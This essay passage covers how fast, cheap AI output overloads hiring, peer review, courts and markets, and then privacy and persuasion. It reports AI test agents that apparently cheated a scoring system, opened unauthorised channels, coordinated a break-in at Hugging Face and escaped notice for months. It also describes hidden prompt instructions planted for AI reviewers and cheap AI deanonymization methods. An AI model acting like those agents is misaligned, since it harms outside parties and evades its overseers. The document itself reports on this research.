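In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how effort can signal ability. Suppose a tailored cover letter is worth two hours of an applicant's time. A competent programmer can write it in one hour and an incompetent programmer needs three, so only the competent programmer gains by writing it. An employer who receives the letter can then infer that the applicant is competent, even if the letter contains no useful facts. If a language model cuts the time to a minute for everyone, both programmers will send a letter and the employer can't use it to tell them apart.

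Effort also shows sincerity, because someone with time for five good letters a week will send them to the five jobs they most want. Knowledge at Wharton's *ai is killing the cover letter* mentions 250 or more candidates for one position. An employer with that many needs to know who would accept the job as well as who could do it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested the theory on Freelancer.com, where employers post small programming jobs and workers apply with a price and a short proposal. The study used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who put more effort into their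 proposals were more likely to complete the job. After language models became common, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and the proposals no longer predicted who would complete the job.

To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without any informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages also fell by 5%, which roughly made up for employers' worse choices, and the total benefit to employers and workers fell by only 1%.

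Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured what happened when the same website introduced its own tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. Workers used it for 16.8% of their letters. The correlation between a letter's tailoring and the employer's decision to contact the worker fell by 51.8%. It fell even for letters that workers had written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters those were.

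The market had depended on effort as a signal, and it lost much of that signal within a month. Employers adapted by relying more on workers' reputation scores, which may make it harder for newcomers to get a first job. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, though they call this result preliminary.

Two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026) suggest one reason the damage may be limited. Language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters.

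### How a backlog grows

Even if every application were honest and informative, someone would still have to read it. LinkedIn reported 45% more job applications in 2025 than a year earlier, according to a news report that Cui and colleagues cite. An employer can ignore most applications, but a scientific journal is supposed to consider every paper it receives.

Suppose a journal can review 110 papers a week. If it receives 100, its reviewers keep up. If submissions rise to 130, the backlog grows by 20 papers a week and reaches 1,040 after a year. A new paper then waits more than nine weeks before anyone starts reading it. If submissions fell back to 100, the backlog would shrink by only ten papers a week and take two years to clear.

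Delays grow even before submissions exceed capacity, because papers arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average number of papers waiting or under review is:

λ / (μ − λ)

Here λ is the number of papers that arrive each week and μ is the number the journal can review. If the journal can review 110 papers a week, the average queue is 10 papers when 100 arrive each week, 21 when 105 arrive, and 109 when 109 arrive. A 9% rise in submissions therefore makes the queue about eleven times as long. An institution with little spare capacity may seem to cope well until shortly before it fails.

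Language models make this more likely because they reduce the work of writing far more than the work of judging. At the speed calculated earlier for a data-centre chip, a large model can write the text of a 6,000-word paper in less than a minute. If three reviewers each spend two hours assessing it, the review takes six hours of their combined time.

### Scientific papers and their reviewers

In science, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewing for NeurIPS took experts 184,000 hours in 2026, or 92 years of full-time work. Reviewers spent three-quarters of those hours on papers that the conference rejected.

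Other venues have grown even faster. AAAI, another AI conference, roughly doubled its submissions in a year, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Researchers also post papers on arXiv, a free online archive where volunteer moderators check submissions without fully reviewing them. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv's monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 2016 to 2024, and only two to double again. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* gives the 2025 figure.

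| Venue | Submissions in 2025 | Submissions in 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 21,575 | 30,709 | 42% |
| AAAI | about 15,000 | over 30,000 | about 100% |
| arXiv, September only | 26,646 | 40,363 | 51% |

AI did not cause all of this growth. NeurIPS submissions had already more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. The organisers of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, say that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research. Machine learning also attracts early users of such tools, so its conferences may not be typical.

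Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT came out, according to Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review*. The journal's editors analysed 6,957 submissions with software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Papers with higher scores were harder to read on average, and reviewers rejected them more often. The analysis shows that the journal had to process more papers without a matching rise in good ones, but not that AI made anyone's research worse, because the software can misjudge individual papers and weaker authors may use AI more.

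Some reviewers have responded by having AI write their reviews. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that an analysis classified over 15,000 ICLR reviews as entirely AI-generated. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* puts the share at 21% for a conference in 2025. *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) records that the organisers of CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, complained of a "collapse in reviewer recruitment". AI tools can quickly produce more papers and reviews, but they don't add people who can tell whether a result is sound.

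In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from 230 publications and institutional records. They identify trustworthy evaluation as the binding constraint, so more writing achieves nothing until evaluation catches up.

### When the extra work is good

A flood of useful submissions is harder to deal with than a flood of worthless ones, where the obvious remedy is to find an easy way to recognise and reject them.

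The programmers who maintain curl, a small program inside countless devices, used to pay for reports of security flaws, but ended the payments after receiving too many poor AI-written reports. Later reports were largely accurate and still overwhelmed them, according to The Business Times' *Forget six fingers. AI's bigger story is quantity*. A maintainer can close a false report, but after a true one someone has to write, test and distribute a repair before an attacker finds the same flaw. The article is an investor's opinion piece and gives no counts, so it is only weak evidence of how large the change was.

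Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told RMF24 that he could no longer look through each day's new papers without AI tools to pick out the valuable ones. Some AI-written papers solve known problems correctly but explain the solution so badly that people struggle to learn from it. Formal proof checkers can confirm such results, as they did for many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, but they don't make the papers easier to understand.

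Courts face both kinds of volume too. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after a court filing cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court decisions worldwide that dealt with such invented material. His collection includes only errors that somebody caught, and it can't show whether courts now receive more filings in total, which is what matters for a backlog.

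Invented cases may also be easier to deal with than valid claims, since a clerk can look up a citation in minutes. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer might now use AI to file a clear and justified claim against a landlord, and a judge would have to hear it. The tenant is better off and the outcome is more just, but everyone behind the tenant in the queue waits longer. Rejecting the claim to save time would defeat the purpose of the court.

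### The flash crash

An older and better documented example of disruption through pace occurred on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

The crash began in the market for E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund started selling 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

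High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. Their programs buy and sell rapidly and hold nothing for long, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold the contracts again, often to one another. This trading raised the total volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though the market had not yet absorbed what it had already sold. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

By then there were few buyers left. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 a safety mechanism at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when it reopened, and the price began to recover.

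Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after sudden price movements, and their staff now had to decide whether it was safe to continue. With so few offers to buy, some sell orders were filled at placeholder prices as low as a penny, which nobody had expected to trade at. More than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% above or below the shares' prices moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices were close to normal by 3 p.m.

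None of the programs needed anything like general intelligence. Within the previous year, the same fund had sold as many contracts by combining manual trading with programs that considered price and time. The first 75,000 had taken more than five hours to sell, which gave other investors time to notice low prices and buy. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

The cause is still disputed. The exchange objected that the fund's sales were only a small share of trading. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to misleading the same market with orders he meant to cancel. On any of these accounts, simple programs moved prices faster than people could judge them. The damage was brief, partly because the exchange could stop the market and undo the worst trades.

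Competition keeps such markets fast. When two firms notice the same profitable trade, the faster one gets all of it. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip for a message between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim found that the typical chance to profit from a price difference between the two cities lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 by 2011. A person takes a few hundred milliseconds just to press a key. A firm that waited for its staff to approve each trade would lose almost all of them, so it has to rely on rules that people set in advance.

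### Cyber attacks at machine speed

Attacks on computer systems used to take skilled people a long time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated attack on a company's network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders to notice and respond, so the result doesn't show that the model could do the same to a well-protected company.

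Skill made the difference here. Earlier models could also write much faster than a person, but they got stuck partway. Once a model can complete an attack, its speed determines how long defenders have to react. A person would probably spread a 20-hour attack over two or three working days, so a company that reviews its security alerts each morning would have a chance to stop it. If a machine finished the same attack in two hours, the morning review would usually come too late.

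In July 2026, AI agents in a cyber security test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Reading all the messages and files at one minute each would take one person about seven months of full-time work.

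The agents worked quickly, but nobody noticed them for a long time. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that they first opened unauthorised channels in May, and that OpenAI did not detect the activity until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI had enough time to notice the problem but lacked monitoring that could pick out the important messages, or perhaps a reason to look. The paper also mentions a case in which OpenAI agents contacted a United Nations data website more than 16,000 times between April and June. That is only about one request every eight minutes, so speed can hardly have been the problem.

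The flash crash is therefore better evidence than the Hugging Face incident that disruption doesn't require broad ability. The fund's selling program could not have broken into anything, even with twelve hundred copies running. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could write code, plan, and coordinate with one another, and METR found that their attack probably grew out of efforts to cheat the test's scoring system. People dispute whether such agents are narrow, and a more capable agent can do more damage at the same speed.

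Defenders can use the same tools. The Business Times reports that one model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems within weeks, including one that people had missed for 27 years. But finding flaws faster helps only if people can also repair them faster, and curl's maintainers have trouble doing that.

### Fees and submission caps

If an institution depends on effort that machines have made unnecessary, one solution is to impose a new cost, such as a submission fee. An author gains by submitting a paper if pV > c + F, where p is the chance of acceptance, V is what acceptance is worth to the author, c is the cost of writing the paper and F is the fee. Without a fee, if acceptance is worth $5,000 and writing costs $500 of the author's time, only papers with at least a 10% chance are worth submitting. If writing costs almost nothing, any paper is worth submitting, but a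 $100 fee would discourage those with less than a 2% chance.

A $100 fee is small for a company laboratory but large for a student in a poor country, so it partly selects for wealth. A fee also replaces only some of what effort provided. Freelancer.com already charged its heaviest users when it introduced its writing tool. Members could send 6 applications a month for free or 100 for $8.95, about nine cents each. The letters still lost much of their value as a signal, because anyone could pay nine cents, whether competent or not. Curl's maintainers instead reduced V by ending their payments, and accurate reports kept coming.

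Caps limit volume without charging anyone. Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month, a rule its organisers call a stopgap. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time, according to The Insider. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of that time. A cap suits that problem, but a paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so five co-authors who took turns could still post ten papers a month.

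ICLR has limited every author to 20 papers for its 2027 conference. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before, so the cap will remove few papers. A second rule, which affects more people, allows authors who have never published at a major conference to submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for ICLR. About 20% of submissions to the previous conference had no qualified reviewer among their authors.

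Arbuzov and colleagues simulated limits like these with a model calibrated to two real experiments on how much reviewers agree. In the model, newcomers made up about 29% of authors.

| Limit on submissions | Papers blocked | Reviewing time saved | Share of the best papers accepted | Share of blocked papers led by newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 91% | none |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | 3.6% | about 4% | 89% | 76% |
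| At least one author with a past acceptance | 10% | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers for each lead author | 24% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

"Best" here means the top 3% of all papers written. The rule for new authors saves little time and mainly burdens newcomers. The two-paper limit saves more time but excludes some excellent work before anyone has read it.

The simulation may make ICLR's rule look worse than it is, because it assumes that newcomers' papers are as good as everyone else's. Of the papers that had no qualified reviewer, ICLR rejected a quarter before full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that had one. Reviewing such papers may therefore waste more time than it does in the simulation. Still, the organisers say that many of these papers were excellent. They also admit that the rule could tempt qualified researchers to put their names on work they had no part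 in.

Arbuzov and colleagues prefer to make reviewing capacity grow with submissions. In their design, one author of every paper has to serve as a reader. These readers rank short summaries of the papers, and only the most promising papers get three full reviews. In the simulation, this took 3.4 hours per paper instead of 6 and selected better papers. The ALMA observatory already asks astronomers who apply for telescope time to rank one another's short proposals. Across more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings showed much the same broad patterns as those of expert panels. But papers are longer and harder to summarise, and authors whose papers were rejected at the first stage would get no written comments.

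### Identity checks and penalties

In January 2026, arXiv began requiring first-time submitters to be endorsed by an established author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Previously, a university email address had been enough. The change mainly affects people without contacts, such as independent researchers and students at little-known institutions. The rule was meant to keep out fraudulent papers and may have stopped some, but submissions still reached a record that September, since most of the growth could come from people who already had access.

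A penalty can target bad work without shutting out newcomers. Since May, authors have risked a year's suspension from arXiv if their papers contain unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director as saying the evidence has to be "incontrovertible". This standard protects honest authors but also lets through bad papers whose references are real. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that experts on research integrity welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

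Enforcement also takes people's time. In 2026 ICML, another machine-learning conference, asked some of its reviewers not to use AI and hid instructions in the papers that would make an AI-written review contain telltale phrases. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* describes how the organisers then checked about 800 suspicious reviews by hand and rejected about 500 papers that the reviewers responsible had submitted. The essay predicts that reviewers will look for hidden marks before they give a paper to a language model, so the method may not work again.

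ArXiv introduced the endorsement rule, the suspensions and the monthly cap within ten months. So institutions can change their rules quickly, but increasing their capacity takes much longer because a qualified reviewer needs years of training.

### Trading halts and deliberate delays

Stock exchanges have the best record of controlling pace. The five-second pause in 2010 was long enough for the price to stop falling. Regulators later introduced longer halts for individual shares and revised the rules for stopping the whole market. In March 2020, when the pandemic caused panic selling, the exchanges stopped all American share trading for 15 minutes on four days. An industry working group concluded that the halts worked as intended.

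Trading halts can also add to the confusion. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times. A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so traders struggled to price funds while some of those shares were not trading.

A small permanent delay protects slow machines from fast ones, but it doesn't give people time to think. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through a long coil of cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. In that time the exchange can update its own prices, so faster traders have less chance to exploit outdated ones.

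Exchanges can use these methods because every trader has to go through the exchange. Nobody has that kind of control over the internet. A company under attack can disconnect its own computers, though this disrupts service for its customers, but it can't make the attacker pause. Halts also depend on monitoring to trigger them. OpenAI could have stopped its own agents at any time, if it had known what they were doing.

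### Machine screening

Machine screening is the only remedy whose capacity can grow as easily as the volume. AAAI tried it for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes this as the first full-scale trial of AI reviews on real submissions at a major conference. The AI reviews served as additional advice, and people still made the decisions. This approach is cautious, but it doesn't reduce the number of papers people have to read.

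A machine can save time only if it rejects some papers by itself. Arbuzov and colleagues include an optional AI gate that rejects 20% of papers for poor writing or basic errors of reasoning, without judging their ideas. In their simulation, the gate saves only 0.4 hours per paper, so a conference could do without it.

Mistakes at such a gate are hard to detect because nobody reads the papers it rejects. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions. If a gate had wrongly rejected 2% of the papers that the conference would otherwise have accepted in 2026, about 150 papers would have been turned away without any person reading them. Organisers could estimate the error rate by sending a random sample of the gate's rejections to human reviewers. A few hundred papers would be enough to reveal a serious problem, and reviewing them would take up little of the time saved.

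Authors can also adapt to a machine more easily than to a changing group of people. They can run their paper through a similar model many times and keep the wording that scores best. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which such changes made AI judgements more favourable without any improvement in the scientific evidence. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. A screening system may therefore look more reliable when tested on old papers than it will be in use. There is less evidence about how authors respond once a conference introduces safeguards.

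### Whether decisions move away from people

Every kind of screening reduces what people have to decide. When Buzzard uses a tool to choose which papers to read, he still judges the mathematics, but only in the papers the tool selected. Similarly, at the software company described earlier, people reviewed a smaller share of the code as programmers submitted more. The volume left too little time to review code as before, so the change didn't depend on anyone believing that machines were better reviewers.

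Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could eventually lose their influence over society through many small changes like this, without any sudden takeover by machines. Their starting point is that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work. People have explicit control through voting and consumer choice. But a government that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes also has to keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative, and a company can't do things that all its employees refuse to do.

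If AI takes over the work, this second kind of influence weakens even though the formal rules stay the same. Competition makes the change hard to resist, since an organisation that keeps people in every decision may lose to one that doesn't, as with trading firms. People could still try to supervise the machines, but the work might be too fast and extensive for them to follow. The effects could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence governments, which would then have less reason to protect workers.

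Peer review and trading show that volume and competition can push people to delegate decisions, often before anyone knows how well the machine will do. They don't show that people are unable to take the decisions back. After the flash crash, regulators imposed trading halts, and competition did not prevent them because they applied to every firm. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while some essential work still required people, they would keep the influence that work gives them.

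Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are sceptical for a different reason. Their *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) compares language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also process more information than any one person could and change how people deal with one another. They reject the idea that large models are becoming independent agents. They argue that a model connects its user with the many people who wrote its training text, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. They also deny that artificial general intelligence would produce a bureaucracy without people.

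People are still in charge when a machine screens papers. They chose the system, set its threshold and decided whether authors could appeal, much as officials decide how a tax office handles its forms. An applicant rejected by a computer may have as much reason to complain about those people as about the software. But the comparison with a tax office is only partly reassuring, because bureaucracies have often been hard for ordinary people to challenge, and clerks could at least refuse an order or point out an absurd result. A system that replaces the clerks removes that check unless someone puts another in its place.

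The two views differ on what would happen as machines took over more of the work. Farrell and Shalizi's account would fit if people kept arguing over the rules and regularly overturned machine decisions. Kulveit and colleagues would have the stronger case if institutions still allowed appeals but had too few people to hear them, or could no longer return to human decisions because nobody had been trained to make them.

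## Privacy and persuasion when everything recorded can be recalled

The effort required once limited how many job applications and scientific papers people wrote, and it has also protected their privacy. A woman's old forum posts, her race results and a photograph of her office may all be public, but a stranger might need days to find them and work out that they concern the same person, so few would bother. A machine that searches and compares text quickly can remove this protection without breaking into anything.

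### Privacy through obscurity

The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog, in *On the Right to Obscurity*, describes obscurity as the protection people have when their personal information is hard for others to obtain or interpret. The US Supreme Court recognised something similar in 1989, in a case about a "rap sheet", a compilation of one person's criminal records. The Court found a privacy interest in the compilation because the records, though public, took an unrealistic amount of work to collect. InterPARES Trust, a research project on archives, calls this "practical obscurity".

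Hartzog and Stutzman (2021), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, argue that internet users rely on obscurity perhaps more than on anything else to protect their privacy. An essay from Stanford CIS (2013), a centre for the study of internet law, concedes that determined searchers with the right tools can always find what they want, but says the effort deters everyone else.

Suppose a fraudster pays an investigator $20 an hour and each investigation takes three days, or 24 hours of work. It costs $480, so it makes sense only for targets from whom the fraudster expects to gain more than that. If software does the same work for $3, the threshold is 160 times lower. The number of people worth investigating then depends on how potential gains vary across the population. One simple assumption is:

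N(c) = N(480) × (480/c)ᵃ

Here N(c) is the number of people worth more than c dollars to the fraudster, and a describes how quickly that number rises as the cost falls. If 1,000 people in a city of a million are worth more than $480 and a is 1, then 160,000 are worth more than $3. If a is 0.5, the number is about 12,600. Either way, most of the new targets are people nobody would have paid an investigator to study.

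The fraudster still needs time to use the results. A budget of $48,000 pays for 100 investigations at the old price and 16,000 at the new one, but spending an hour on each of the 16,000 profiles would take one person about eight years of full-time work. The lower price therefore matters most when software can also act on the profiles.

The figure of $3 is realistic. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts with little more than a person's name and employer and searches public sources for the rest. They report that it produced profiles with over 90% factual accuracy in under ten minutes, for less than $3 each. The accuracy figure doesn't account for facts the agent missed.

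Some of the most revealing facts come from combining sources. In one example, a student posts about a first accepted paper, with the name hidden, and elsewhere mentions good food near campus. Together with the post's regional label and a public list of accepted papers, these remarks can identify the student.

### Inferring traits from ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) tested how much language models could infer about people from their online comments. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles and worked out by hand, where the comments allowed it, each user's age, sex, location, income and four other traits. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 answers they were reasonably sure of, with accuracy ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. It inferred that one user lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook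 turn", a manoeuvre common there.

These figures measure agreement with human readers, since nobody asked the users whether the answers were true. The success rate would probably be lower for an average user, because the researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. Even when two human readers labelled the same trait and both felt reasonably sure, they agreed on 222 of 246 answers, or about 90%.

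The difference in cost was much larger than the difference in accuracy. The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labelling, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 went through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or less than four cents per profile. It finished 244 times as fast, but it ran eight requests at once, so each stream was about 30 times as fast as a person.

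After commercial software removed the names, places and dates it could detect in users' text, GPT-4 still correctly identified about 55% of their locations, down from 86%. Local slang and habits can reveal where someone lives even if they never name the place.

### Linking anonymous accounts

Traits narrow down who someone might be, and a further search can sometimes identify the person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers gave an AI agent with web search a description of each user, with names and links removed. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67%, named the wrong person 25 times, and declined to answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In two smaller tests on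 Reddit users, the agent identified 25% and 52%, and between 10% and 28% of the names it gave were wrong.

People who link their accounts publicly have made little effort to hide, so others may be much harder to find. The researchers also tried the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, it appeared to identify nine and probably got two wrong. The researchers had no list of correct answers, so they judged these matches themselves.

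In a larger experiment, the system looked for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The results give recall (the share of people it matched correctly) at two levels of precision (the share of its matches that were right).

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search for similar summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
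| Search, then comparison by a reasoning model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Success also depends on how much people write. Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across film forums at 90% precision. They identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### Stored knowledge and fast comparison

A model might recognise people because it memorised their posts during training. To check this, Staab and colleagues gave several models the openings of 720 comments and asked them to continue each one. The models reproduced almost none of the original text, apart from a few well-known jokes, links and quotations.

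GPT-4 used its stored knowledge of the world, such as where drivers make hook turns. In one comparison, it correctly inferred 84% of the traits that human readers needed a search engine to work out, and 78% of those that required more reasoning but no search. GPT-4 had no search engine and, unlike the human readers, couldn't see which forum each comment came from.

In the work by Lermen and colleagues, search alone found 4.4% of people at 99% precision. Fast comparison of the best 100 candidates for each person raised this to 45.1%. A person who spent two minutes on each of these nearly 99,000 candidates would need about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

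The researchers think the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would and mainly lower the cost of an investigation. They can't rule out that the models also relied on memory, because the training data probably included Hacker News and Reddit. But giving the model more time to reason raised recall at 99% precision from 36% to 45%, which memory alone would not explain.

### Wrong matches in large populations

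Everyone in the Hacker News experiment had an account for the system to find. In a real search, most people may have none, and each of them is a chance to name somebody wrongly. Lermen and colleagues express precision as:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of people who have a matching account. Among these people, T is the share the system matches to the correct account, and M is the share it matches to the wrong one. F is the share of people without a matching account whom the system still matches to an account.

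Suppose T is 50%, M is 0.5% and F is 1%. The results for a search covering a million people would be:

| People with an account to find | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,950 | 33% |
| 100 | 50 | about 10,000 | 0.5% |

A system can avoid many of these errors by naming only the matches it is most confident about. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method would still find about 9% of those people at 90% precision. That precision would require the method to make only about one false match per million people, but they tested it on just 5,000 people without a match. Even if it made no false matches among those 5,000, its false-match rate could still be 0.06%, and at that rate more than 98% of the matches it named would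 be wrong. The objection about large populations therefore still holds when true matches are rare.

Websites could make such searches harder again by limiting bulk downloads. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can prevent the searches, because the steps involved (summarising, searching and ranking) look like ordinary use.

### Why more claims may persuade

The evidence suggests that a detailed profile of someone does little to help change their political views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's age, party and earlier reasoning,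 made it only 0.43 points more persuasive on average.

Personal details may matter more in fraud, where a message has to look like it comes from a colleague or a bank. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents compiled comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets. People clicked on the agents' fraudulent emails about as often as on those written by human experts.

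In a political argument, a model's large memory and high speed let it supply many relevant facts at once and answer each objection as soon as it comes up. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Answering objections may have helped, but the conversations also took longer and contained more text.

The researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies at random. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

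The most persuasive models were often less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average condition.

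False claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that produces many factual claims probably runs out of reliable ones.

The random assignment shows that asking the models for facts made them more persuasive. It doesn't show that the number of facts was the cause, since the same instruction may also have improved the arguments in other ways. All the persuaders were machines, so the experiments couldn't show whether speed gave them an advantage over people.

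In one experiment, speed did make up for a weaker model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. As in other cases, this took many attempts and a useful checker, though here the checker was itself a version of GPT-4o.

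### Debate champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policies by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

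| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes are relative to a conversation about a neutral subject. The lead in the last row is measured against AI in the same experiment, while the other leads use an average across three experiments.

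Forty-three debaters spent eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

In a further condition, the AI had to write at the debaters' pace. Its messages shrank from 294 words to 55, and it waited 92 seconds before each reply instead of answering almost at once. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, which is good evidence that the lead depended on how much it could write in the time available. But the slowed AI still performed as well as elite debaters, so speed explains its lead over them but not its skill in argument.

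The researchers changed message length and reply speed together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't separate speed from knowledge, because a fast machine with little information about British policy could not have filled its messages with relevant claims. Giving the debaters a library of prepared facts to paste into their replies would have been a useful test, but the researchers had disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text.

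The number of claims is only part of the explanation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The coached debaters made only about five (assuming their increase of 1.6 claims was a 54% rise), yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, perhaps because they chose better arguments.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would also give money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After a typed conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The sums were small, and the canvassers might have done better in their usual work, where people can see or hear them.

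### Whether the effects last and reach people

These persuasive effects fade substantially. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the policy conversations five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

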